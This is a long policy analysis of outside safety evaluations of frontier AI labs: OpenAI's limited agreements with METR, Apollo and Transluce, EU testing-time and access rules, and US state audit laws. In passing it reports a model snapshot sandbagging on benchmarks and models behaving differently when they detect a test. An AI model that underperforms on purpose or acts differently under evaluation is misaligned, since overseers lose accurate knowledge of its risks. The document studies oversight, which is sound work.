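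OpenAI agreed to a smaller assessment, in which METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards its successes. METR will be able to sample checkpoints and transcripts from the run and read OpenAI's monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive than what METR outlines in their alignment assessment proposal". The two have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's systems for detecting misbehaviour, but have not settled what it will cover.

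Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, called METR's task extremely narrow. It is narrow, but METR may set its own priorities within the run, revise its searches and design further experiments. With checkpoints from different points in training, it could find out roughly when a behaviour appeared and what the model was being rewarded for at the time. In July, OpenAI had excluded questions about training from METR's investigation. METR can't compare this run with others, so a clean result would reveal little about the rest of OpenAI's models.

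Neither company has announced how long METR's work at OpenAI will last. The length matters more than it would for a fixed set of tests, because METR will choose new experiments based on what it finds, and its permission to revise its searches will be of little use if access ends after the first round.

### The approved list and the attestation rule

OpenAI decides which of its employees Apollo may speak to about the assessment, though Apollo can ask to add people to the list. If an employee who is not on the list approaches the assessors, they have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Further questions about confidential information also go through the company.

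A second rule bars Apollo from publishing a claim on an employee's word alone. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement confirming the fact, or establish the fact independently, for instance from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest and Apollo can't find other evidence, Apollo must leave the claim out of its report. It may then tell readers that OpenAI declined an attestation and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

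Requiring documents or confirmation is defensible. Employees can be wrong about systems they don't run, and a published rumour about a safety failure would be hard to correct. The rule also makes the final report stronger. A developer takes some risk if it refuses to confirm a true statement, because readers will learn of the refusal.

When Apollo requests attestation, OpenAI learns what somebody has said. Only employees on an approved list may speak freely, and perhaps only a few of them know about the monitoring system, so OpenAI could often guess who said it. An engineer who foresees this may prefer to say nothing. The rule also uses up part of Apollo's four months, because Apollo has to wait for OpenAI's answer or search for other evidence. Private interviews, which METR had proposed in October, would protect the employee better, and Apollo could still check the claim before publishing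 it.

### Less than an employee's access

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An engineer may casually mention on Slack that a test looks broken without this ever appearing in a formal report. Von Arx also thought that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, which is difficult when the company has chosen which employees they talk to.

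Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and can give each of them different terms. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the published agreements support its description of OpenAI's control. The most important omission, according to thezvi, was that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic had named such checks as a purpose of embedded evaluation when it announced the Accenture partnership. Transluce intends to come closer to this in its second assessment by studying how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model.

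OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns so that the industry can develop good practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's announcement calls the agreements a first phase, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company plans more embedded engagements in the longer term.

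The reply justifies starting with pilots, because a company that has never had outsiders working among its researchers will make mistakes, and it is better to make them over six weeks than to lock them into a long contract. It doesn't justify the approved list or the lack of Slack access. Anthropic had the same lack of standards a month earlier, and it told its staff to treat METR's researchers as colleagues. OpenAI also had METR's proposal to work from, and Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's existing standard for the minimum conditions of outside evaluations.

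OpenAI's published terms are better in some respects than what is known of Anthropic's. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee, which doesn't depend on the goodwill of the staff whose work Transluce is assessing. METR has no reported equivalent at Anthropic, where its main recourse is to complain in public. But it is unclear whether the committee can extend an access window, and a two-week appeal would take up a third of Transluce's pilot.

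Calvin thought the four projects were reasonable first steps towards broader ones, and thezvi was glad that they were happening. Neither view contradicts the complaint that the projects fall well short of what Altman promised. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House accord it had signed in September, and didn't mention Altman's personal pledge. thezvi took this as a sign that the company was retreating from the pledge to the weaker accord. He was more encouraged when OpenAI later released data over time on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text.

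### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Three OpenAI safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation lost their jobs before the company announced the assessments. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical point of contact for two of the outside evaluators. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. He takes no position on whether OpenAI was right.

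The researchers have focused on what the agreements reveal about OpenAI. Balesni said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in their access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. All three argued that the structure of the assessments would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted.

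The two accounts don't directly contradict each other, since OpenAI could have enforced a legitimate confidentiality rule while also reducing what it would show outsiders. Judging the dismissals requires knowing exactly what the three shared and what permission they had. The researchers have reason to be angry with their former employer, but they were also well placed to see how it dealt with evaluators.

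Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may affect the new assessments. Staff on the approved list know that three colleagues who helped outside investigators were later dismissed over sharing information with outsiders. A cautious employee may answer only the question asked and leave out information that would have helped Apollo know where to look. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing clear rules on what staff may say and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

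### Fixed terms and open-ended placements

A fixed term gives an evaluator a deadline and, if the developer can't end it early, some security until then. It also lets the public know when to expect a report, and Apollo has promised two. If neither appeared within a reasonable time after its four-month term, people would ask why, and OpenAI could not suppress the assessment as quietly as a company could have withdrawn from METR's pilot.

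Evaluators with fixed-term access usually want another term, which weakens the arrangement. Transluce intends to return to OpenAI in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about release decisions. They will probably still be negotiating the details while Transluce writes its first report and OpenAI reviews it for redactions. A harsh report could lead OpenAI to agree to less access next time. A six-week assessment also lets a developer avoid an awkward request by delaying it until January.

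If METR's placement at Anthropic really is open-ended, METR won't run out of time waiting for information. If Anthropic takes three weeks to produce a file, METR can read it in the fourth. It can also follow a model from early training through internal use to release, and see whether Anthropic keeps a safety promise after attention has moved elsewhere. Even frequent short assessments would miss some of this.

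But METR may be under the same pressure every day. Unless its agreement requires Anthropic to give notice or a good reason before ending access, each critical finding puts the placement at risk, and METR has more to lose than an evaluator in the last week of a pilot. Publicity offers some protection, because Anthropic would find it hard to remove six well-known outsiders without explanation. Anthropic could more easily let their access weaken gradually, by inviting them to fewer meetings or answering them more slowly, until they had little real access left.

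Long placements also turn outside evaluators into colleagues. Friendly relations help METR get useful information, but they may make its staff reluctant to write something that would embarrass the people they work with, and some may come to want jobs at the company. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic can make METR's staff leave. OpenAI's protocols include rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These rules matter at least as much for a placement with no end date, because relationships have longer to form.

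An open-ended placement can also run for a long time without producing a report. METR will publish its assessments and has asked developers to allow timely publication, but no one has announced a date for the first report from inside Anthropic.

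## European Union rules: twenty business days and the power to demand access

Two European Union instruments cover outside access to frontier models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, from July 2025, contains the figure of twenty business days and is a set of commitments that developers can choose to sign. The AI Act, a June 2024 law, lets the European Commission, the Union's executive body, demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. Evaluators such as METR can cite the Code when they ask for more time, but only the Commission can use the Act's powers.

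### What the Code promises evaluators

The safety and security chapter of the Code covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could do harm on a large scale. Developers that sign it commit to a full risk assessment before they put such a model on the market. Appendix 3.4 lists what the people testing the model must have, including enough time to design or adapt their evaluations, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk and on how new the method is. The appendix gives a minimum of 20 business days as an example that is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods".

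Signatories therefore promise adequate time, with 20 business days given only as an example. Ten days could be enough if evaluators were rerunning a familiar test, but even 20 could be too few if they had to invent a new one. The access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose list at least 20 business days even for minor updates, which makes the figure look like a fixed minimum, but developers have not agreed to one.

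Still, a developer can't ignore the example. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk. Under that definition, the passage implies that most evaluations need at least twenty days, so a developer that offers five for an ordinary test should have a reason. It might argue that another passage calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, which is a good argument for a modest update but a poor one for its most capable model yet.

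Signing the Code is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the AI Act's obligations, but it can show compliance in another way. Under the Code's objectives, a signatory's adherence is not conclusive evidence that it has complied with the Act. The Commission therefore probably couldn't fine a company just for giving an evaluator fifteen days. It would have to show that the company's evaluations did not meet its legal duties, and the short window would be part of the evidence.

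The twenty-day example applies to both a developer's own testers and outside evaluators. Appendix 3.4 of the Code covers "model evaluation teams" in general, and under Appendix 3.5 developers promise independent external evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources on the same terms. Both groups should also have enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. A developer that gave four evaluators twenty days each could therefore still break its promise if they all had to share one overloaded connection.

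The text doesn't say clearly when the twenty days begin and end. They cover a list of tasks, some of which don't need a working connection, such as designing tests before access starts and analysing results after it ends. A developer could therefore argue that ten days of access, with a week on either side for preparation and analysis, counts as twenty. Evaluators would reply that they can't adapt or debug a test without the model. The glossary doesn't define a business day, so it is also unclear whose public holidays count.

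Each signatory must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report describing the access and resources its internal and external evaluators had, or it can have the outside evaluators send their information to the Office directly. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, but the Code allows up to 15 more business days if the developer acts in good faith and supplies an interim version. The Office may therefore not learn about a four-day window until three weeks after the launch. The public may not learn about it at all, because the published summary only has to include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards.

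### When a developer may skip outside evaluation

With two exceptions, signatories must get a separate outside evaluation for each systemic risk. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A biology test by SecureBio would therefore not count toward the commitment on loss of control.

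A developer may skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must either predate the chapter or have passed a full assessment, with its report lodged at the AI Office. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
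- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

This is sensible for a small update, and it saves evaluators' time for models that need it. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and a model that deliberately underperformed on the benchmarks could meet the second condition. Apollo Research found this sandbagging in a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developer must justify the comparison in its Model Report, so the AI Office can at least challenge it.

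The other exception applies when a developer searches early and still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days, the same length as the example for testing. A developer that ran such a call and then gave the chosen evaluator 20 business days would need 40 business days, or eight weeks, plus any time spent choosing. If it finds nobody, it may go ahead without outside testing, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. There is no guidance on how large that allowance should be.

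It is also unclear what happens when qualified evaluators exist but turn down the work because the window is too short. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 partly for lack of time. If a developer could count such a refusal as a failed search, it could avoid the commitment by offering terms that no careful evaluator would accept. Under its recitals, the Code should be read in line with its purpose, which would rule this out. The exception is for a shortage of evaluators, and here the developer would have caused the shortage.

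### Access after release

Signatories also commit to giving "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market. This includes access to the most capable version, its chain of thought where there is one, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code sets no number of days for this access, but a developer can't normally delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. The developer also promises not to retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service.

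For its most capable models, a developer has to update the Model Report at least every six months, based on a new full assessment. The developer can reuse earlier work that still holds, and doesn't have to update the report if the model hasn't changed or if it will release a more capable one within a month. Frontier developers release models often enough that many will never reach the six-month mark. When one does, the Code gives outside evaluators a second chance to examine the model, without a launch deadline. METR wanted to avoid the same deadline pressure when it assessed four companies at once.

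### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, ties access to the question under study. One of its conditions, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The condition sets no number of days. Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote the standard, which *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists as *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, in a first version updated on 4 December 2025.

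AEF-1 is for independent third parties, whereas the European commitments also cover a developer's own testers. Evaluators and developers can adopt AEF-1 for any evaluation anywhere, as Transluce did for its pilot at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues think such standards save time because they leave the two sides less to negotiate.

A rule that requires "sufficient" time suits evaluators who ask narrow questions. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, which may have been enough for the limited comparison it published. But a developer and an evaluator can sincerely disagree about how much time is sufficient, and the developer controls access during the dispute. A fixed number of days is a cruder standard, but it is much easier to check whether a developer has met it.

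### Counting the days before real releases

The table below counts business days from first access to the day before release, including both. The dates come from miclchen's list and Anthropic's system card. The GPT-5 count runs from Thursday 10 July to Wednesday 6 August 2025, a total of twenty business days. Apollo received its first Opus 4.6 checkpoint on a Saturday, so that count begins on Monday 26 January, when the second one arrived.

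| Model | Evaluator | First access | Release | Business days between | What is known about the testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 20 | Preliminary results went to OpenAI on the 17th day |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 5 | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 7 | "8 days", which must include part of a weekend |
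| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 8 | No formal assessment; Apollo indicated a shorter window |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 15 | Testing ended on the 6th day |

Only METR's work on GPT-5 reaches twenty business days, and only on the most generous count, because METR sent OpenAI its preliminary results with three business days left. The gap between access and release can overstate the time spent testing. For SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5, the gap was 15 business days, but testing took only the first six. On a British calendar, which excludes Good Friday and Easter Monday, the figures would be 13 and four.

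The time between first access and release is longer than the testing time because it also includes set-up, any switch to a new checkpoint and the developer's review of the results. A developer would have to grant access perhaps five or six weeks before release to give evaluators twenty full business days of testing.

These counts show how far common practice fell short of the twenty days that the drafters thought suitable for most tests. Apollo's eight days were 40% of that period, and UK AISI's five days with Sonnet 4.5 were 25%. The counts don't prove that any developer broke the Code, because twenty days is an example, some of the tests were narrow, and an evaluator may have needed less time.

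### Arguments for a fixed minimum

The main argument for a minimum is that short evaluations produce wrong answers. Charnock and colleagues point out that more time lets evaluators find dangerous abilities they would otherwise miss and rerun suspicious results before raising a false alarm. Developers have a direct interest in avoiding false alarms. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) reports that outside evaluators broadly agree that thoroughness depends closely on the length of access. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, and evaluators can be expected to want more time. But he also gives a reason that doesn't depend on their opinion: models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test, and it takes time to build tests that allow for this.

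A minimum would also change the negotiation. An evaluator that wants three weeks now has to ask a company it hopes to work with again. If twenty business days were the rule, a company that wanted to give less time would have to ask for an exception. Outsiders could check compliance by counting the days, whereas they can hardly judge from a system card whether an evaluator had "adequate" time.

Competition makes a common rule even more valuable. A developer that gives evaluators four weeks may see a rival launch first, so each company has a reason to cut testing short even if all of them would prefer to do it properly. A minimum testing period that applied to everyone would remove the advantage of rushing. A voluntary code can't fully remove it, because the company most willing to rush can decline to sign.

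### Objections to a fixed minimum

The most obvious drawback is delay. If the twenty business days begin only when the final model is ready, the launch slips by four calendar weeks. Users would wait longer for a model that might be safer than the one they already have, or that could help them defend their computers against attack. The delay is shorter if evaluators start on an earlier version while the developer finishes the model.

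The problem with that solution is that the model changes during the window, so evaluators may spend their twenty days on a version the public will never use. But restarting the count for each new version would give developers a reason to delay fixing known faults until after launch. Charnock and colleagues stress the value of stable access to one version, since nobody can replicate a result on a model that is no longer available. A workable minimum would therefore apply to a near-final version, with a short check at the end, much as Anthropic did with its own slower tests of Opus 4.6.

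Evaluations also take staff time on both sides. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a single liaison could reduce the burden on the developer. The shortage of evaluators may be the harder problem. A year has about 250 business days, so a team that spent twenty on each model, one after another, could test twelve. If five developers each released four models a year that needed full testing, each of the four named risks would require two teams, or eight in all. With fewer teams, some models would wait or go untested. Requiring twenty days for every model could therefore leave evaluators with less time for the most dangerous ones.

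Finally, no fixed number of days suits every evaluation method. An automated set of questions may take two days, while a trial in which people attempt a task with a model's help can take many weeks. A developer could also treat the minimum as a maximum and end access on the twentieth day, whatever the evaluators had just found. Uuk wants longer evaluations, but for those the Commission runs, he asks for a period that matches the model's complexity and risk and that the Commission can extend, without proposing a number of days.

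These are good objections to a rigid rule, but they are much weaker against a default that a developer can depart from if it states a reason. The Code comes close to such a default. A signatory must describe the resources it gave its evaluators, but no provision expressly requires it to explain why it gave them fewer than twenty business days.

### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

The AI Act gives the Commission several powers over developers of general-purpose models, whom the Act calls providers. Under Article 91, it can request documents and other information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

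If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluation can check whether the developer is meeting its obligations or, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, whether the model poses systemic risks. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation can take place before the model's release. Article 93 then allows the Commission to demand corrective steps and make a developer's commitments legally binding.

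Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer for failing to give it access, among other grounds. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum is therefore 3%, or about eleven days' turnover. That is a serious sum, but a developer racing a competitor might accept it in exchange for a few weeks' head start. Uuk pointed out in April that the Act mentions periodic penalty payments without setting out the grounds, procedure or maximum for them. Such payments would suit a dispute over access better than a single fine, because they grow for as long as the developer refuses to comply.

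### What a demand for access must contain

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, and a time limit. It can also set minimum standards for how quickly the model responds and how much work it can process at once, which the testers who complained to Axios about sharing a slow endpoint did not have.

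Testers may get access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code and the computers it runs on, as well as every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially hinder the evaluation. The European Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the testers do, so that the company can't study the tests and prepare the model for them. On paper, this goes well beyond what OpenAI has agreed with its four assessors.

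The time limit is the deadline for the developer to open access. The article on access sets no minimum or maximum length for the evaluation that follows. Uuk had criticised the draft for leaving the length entirely to the Commission. He wanted longer periods for models with systemic risk or when the experts asked for them, and a power to extend at any stage. The article contains none of these. By contrast, a developer facing a possible fine is guaranteed at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

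The omission matters less here than it would in a private contract, where an evaluator needs a guaranteed period because the developer can end access. The Commission decides when it has seen enough, and the developer must keep providing what the evaluation requires. A developer could still object that an evaluation had taken too long, since the access must be appropriate to its purpose. The experts have more reason to worry than the Commission does, because they depend on it to give them enough time, and its officials may also want a quick result.

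In urgent cases, the European Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. An unfinished evaluation wouldn't be enough by itself. But with this power, the Commission doesn't have to end its inquiry when a model launches, which is when an outside evaluator's access usually ends.

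### Private evaluators acting for the Commission

These rules don't give METR, Apollo or any other private evaluator a right of access. If a developer cuts their access from three weeks to three days, they can't use Article 92 to demand the rest. They may be able to alert the AI Office, which has complaint and whistleblower tools, but the Office would decide whether to act, probably long after the model's release.

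Outside experts can use the Commission's powers only if the Commission appoints them. It can choose experts through an open call, keep a standing list of them, hire them under the EU's ordinary spending rules, or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. The developer may object that an expert isn't independent or qualified. Only the Commission can end an appointment, and only if it seriously doubts the expert's independence, the expert fails to keep information secure, or the developer clearly proves its objection. The Commission therefore can't remove an expert merely for unwelcome findings, a protection that evaluators working under a developer's contract aren't known to have.

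The independence rules could disadvantage the most experienced evaluators. The Commission has to consider any contracts an expert has had, over at least the previous 12 months, with the developer being evaluated or any other developer. METR, Apollo and Transluce all have recent agreements with OpenAI. Such contracts count against an expert but don't exclude them. Strict exclusion would be a mistake because so few qualified people are available. Uuk recommended ignoring past ties until August 2028, so that people could move from the companies into evaluation, and tightening the rules after that. He also objected that the draft didn't require experts to declare their interests, but the final regulation does.

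### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported, and the office sent its first requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU and 29 August was a Saturday.

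One set of requests concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. The AI Office headed its letters "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes such requests to model developers as legally binding. For some other AI systems, however, a "simple" request carries no duty to reply, so the heading leaves some doubt about what would have happened to a company that didn't reply.

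In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had asked about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, names the two companies as recipients and connects the requests to the summer's break-ins at Hugging Face and three other organisations. The Office had apparently decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen's description matches the August requests on safety, so she was probably referring to the same letters. If the questions about external evaluation covered dates and resources, the Office may already know how long each evaluator had, information that is mostly not public.

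These accounts, the latest from 2 December, describe requests for information but mention no fines and no evaluation under Article 92. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and asking for documents before demanding a model's weights is reasonable. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. But nobody yet knows how quickly a developer would comply with a demand for access, or how long the Commission would let its experts keep that access.

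Legal experts also disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, according to Bot Mutiny. One likely difficulty is that about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model, while developers' duties mostly depend on placing a model on the European market. The Code also calls for signatories to manage risks during development, but it can't extend the law. If the Act doesn't cover models that companies use only internally, the Commission could demand access to GPT-5.6 Sol and still have no right to examine the model behind most of the attack.

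## United States laws and agreements on outside audits

Three US states now have comprehensive safety laws for frontier AI, all based on the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that only the Illinois law requires outside audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed that law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It gives auditors the right to see a developer's records but doesn't guarantee them a minimum amount of time to read them. In September, California passed two more laws, which regulate auditors but don't require any company to hire one.

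| Law | Who needs an audit | What the auditor may see | Minimum time | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | "All materials reasonably necessary" | None | Penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Whatever the company agrees to show | None | No penalty |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Whatever the company agrees to show | None | No penalty, but the auditor must report important gaps in access |
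| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Whatever the company agrees to show | None | No penalty |

### Who needs an audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits only for a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets the definition, whichever is later. Lawmakers originally planned to start the requirement in 2027, according to the Daily Herald.

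The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the Act, which requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

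None of this expressly requires the auditor to test a model. A company with a dangerous new model could in principle pass if it had followed its framework and described the danger honestly. SB 315 therefore creates an audit in the narrow sense, and the company itself writes much of the standard it is audited against.

This does let developers make a promise about testing time enforceable. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If a developer's framework promised outside evaluators at least 20 business days with each new model, the auditor would have to check whether they got that time, and the state could fine the company if they didn't. But the company could also drop the promise shortly before a rushed launch. It would have 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification, and the model might already be on sale by then.

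For pre-release testing, the Act requires only disclosure. When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Developers don't have to reveal how many days each evaluator had, so if one announces that three organisations tested its model, readers can't tell whether the testing took three days or three weeks.

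### What the auditor may see, and for how long

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. To protect trade secrets, SB 315 lets the developer control how the auditor reads them. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement, and accept limits on taking notes or copying files. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo instead allows OpenAI to withhold information to protect its intellectual property.

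The Act doesn't define "materials". Policies, test reports and minutes clearly qualify. Logs probably do too, since an auditor can hardly check whether a company followed its monitoring policy without seeing some of the monitoring records. An auditor's right to run the model is much less certain.

The permitted security measures also make time more important, because auditors who can't copy a document have to finish with it on site and go back if a later interview contradicts it. METR's investigators had a similar difficulty when they wrote up their OpenAI findings off site. Yet SB 315 doesn't set a number of days, guarantee a return visit, or limit how long a company may take to produce a file.

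Two provisions indirectly protect the auditor's time. Audits must be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the report must include the detailed assessment of internal controls. An auditor could argue that a week is too short to meet either requirement. However, the duty to follow auditing standards falls on the auditor, while the Act's penalties apply to the developer.

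There is also no deadline for finishing the audit. The company must "annually retain" an auditor, and it has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. An auditor hired in December 2028 might deliver the report well into 2029. This helps if the auditor needs more time, but a company could also stall to keep awkward findings about one year's models unpublished until the next year's models had replaced them.

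### Refusing an audit or ending it early

In Illinois, a developer that fails to have the required audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The smallest company that could need an audit has annual revenue of $500 million, so $1 million is about 18 hours of its revenue. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to about eleven days' revenue for large developers of general-purpose models. The largest American developers could treat the Illinois penalty as a minor cost, though they would probably worry more about the publicity.

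Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. An auditor denied access can't enforce the access right under the Act and would have to complain to the state or rely on its contract. The Act also doesn't list denying access as a punishable violation, so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the necessary materials was not the audit the Act requires. That argument should be easy to make if the company showed the auditor none of the materials, and much harder if it showed the auditor all of them but only for four days.

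Early termination is a larger gap. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act has no rule against dismissing one partway through an audit. If a company replaced an auditor that asked difficult questions, and the second auditor completed a report, the company would appear to have met its duty for the year. It would not have to tell the state or the public about the first auditor, which makes this option similar to the silent exit that METR offered four companies in early 2026.

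The independence rules help a little by barring either side from having a financial interest in the other and barring fees that depend on the results. It is unclear whether a large consulting contract counts as a financial interest, which would matter for a firm like Accenture. A developer could also reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it the next year, since the Act doesn't require developers to change auditors.

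SB 315 forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the Act to the state, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, but it does not list the outside auditor. An engineer who told the auditor about a disabled monitoring system might have some protection under Illinois's general whistleblower law, but would be safer calling the attorney general's hotline. The omission is regrettable, given that OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had worked with outside investigators.

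The state receives a redacted copy of the audit report. The developer may remove trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why. The attorney general might therefore have to judge whether an audit was adequate without the information needed to do so.

SB 315 also doesn't require developers to admit outside investigators after a serious accident, a duty that critics of METR's six-day investigation wanted. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, and officials must review the report. The next annual auditor could examine whether the company had followed its own incident procedures.

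### A yearly audit and a minimum period of access

A company can fulfil a duty to obtain an audit each year while leaving its auditor very little time, because the duty covers only the result. A right to a minimum period of access protects the auditor's time to do the work.

A developer might hire a qualified firm every November and put 5,000 pages of policies, test results and incident records in a reading room, where two auditors can spend three days reading but can't copy anything. If each auditor reads different pages for seven hours a day at two minutes a page, together they will read 1,260 pages, about a quarter of the total, and have no time left for interviews. The developer could then publish their report within 30 days and announce that it has passed its annual independent audit.

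The company has hired a third party, shown it all the relevant materials and published the report. Illinois could object that three days were too few for a proper audit, and a court might agree. But the attorney general would first have to find out how long the auditors had, and then prove what an adequate audit of a frontier developer requires, when there is little settled practice to go by. If the law guaranteed auditors 20 business days, the attorney general would only have to show that they got three.

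The auditors have some power to negotiate for more time, because their report has to describe whether the company substantially complied with section 10. If they refuse to give a view because they ran out of time, the company may be unable to publish a report that meets the Act's requirements, and that failure is punishable. An audit firm with a reputation to protect might use this to get more days, but the company can choose a firm that mainly wants the contract next November and probably wouldn't press for them.

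More frequent audits are a poor substitute for longer ones. Five annual audits of three days each add up to 15 days, but the models and files are new each time, so the auditors may never get past the introductory documents. A single 15-day audit would let them trace a problem from the policy to the logs to the people responsible. But a right to 20 days of access does little good if nobody has to hire an auditor. The law needs to require audits and give auditors enough time, and Illinois has enacted the audit requirement.

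### California's two laws on auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, called it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments in his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the agency has recognised as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems.

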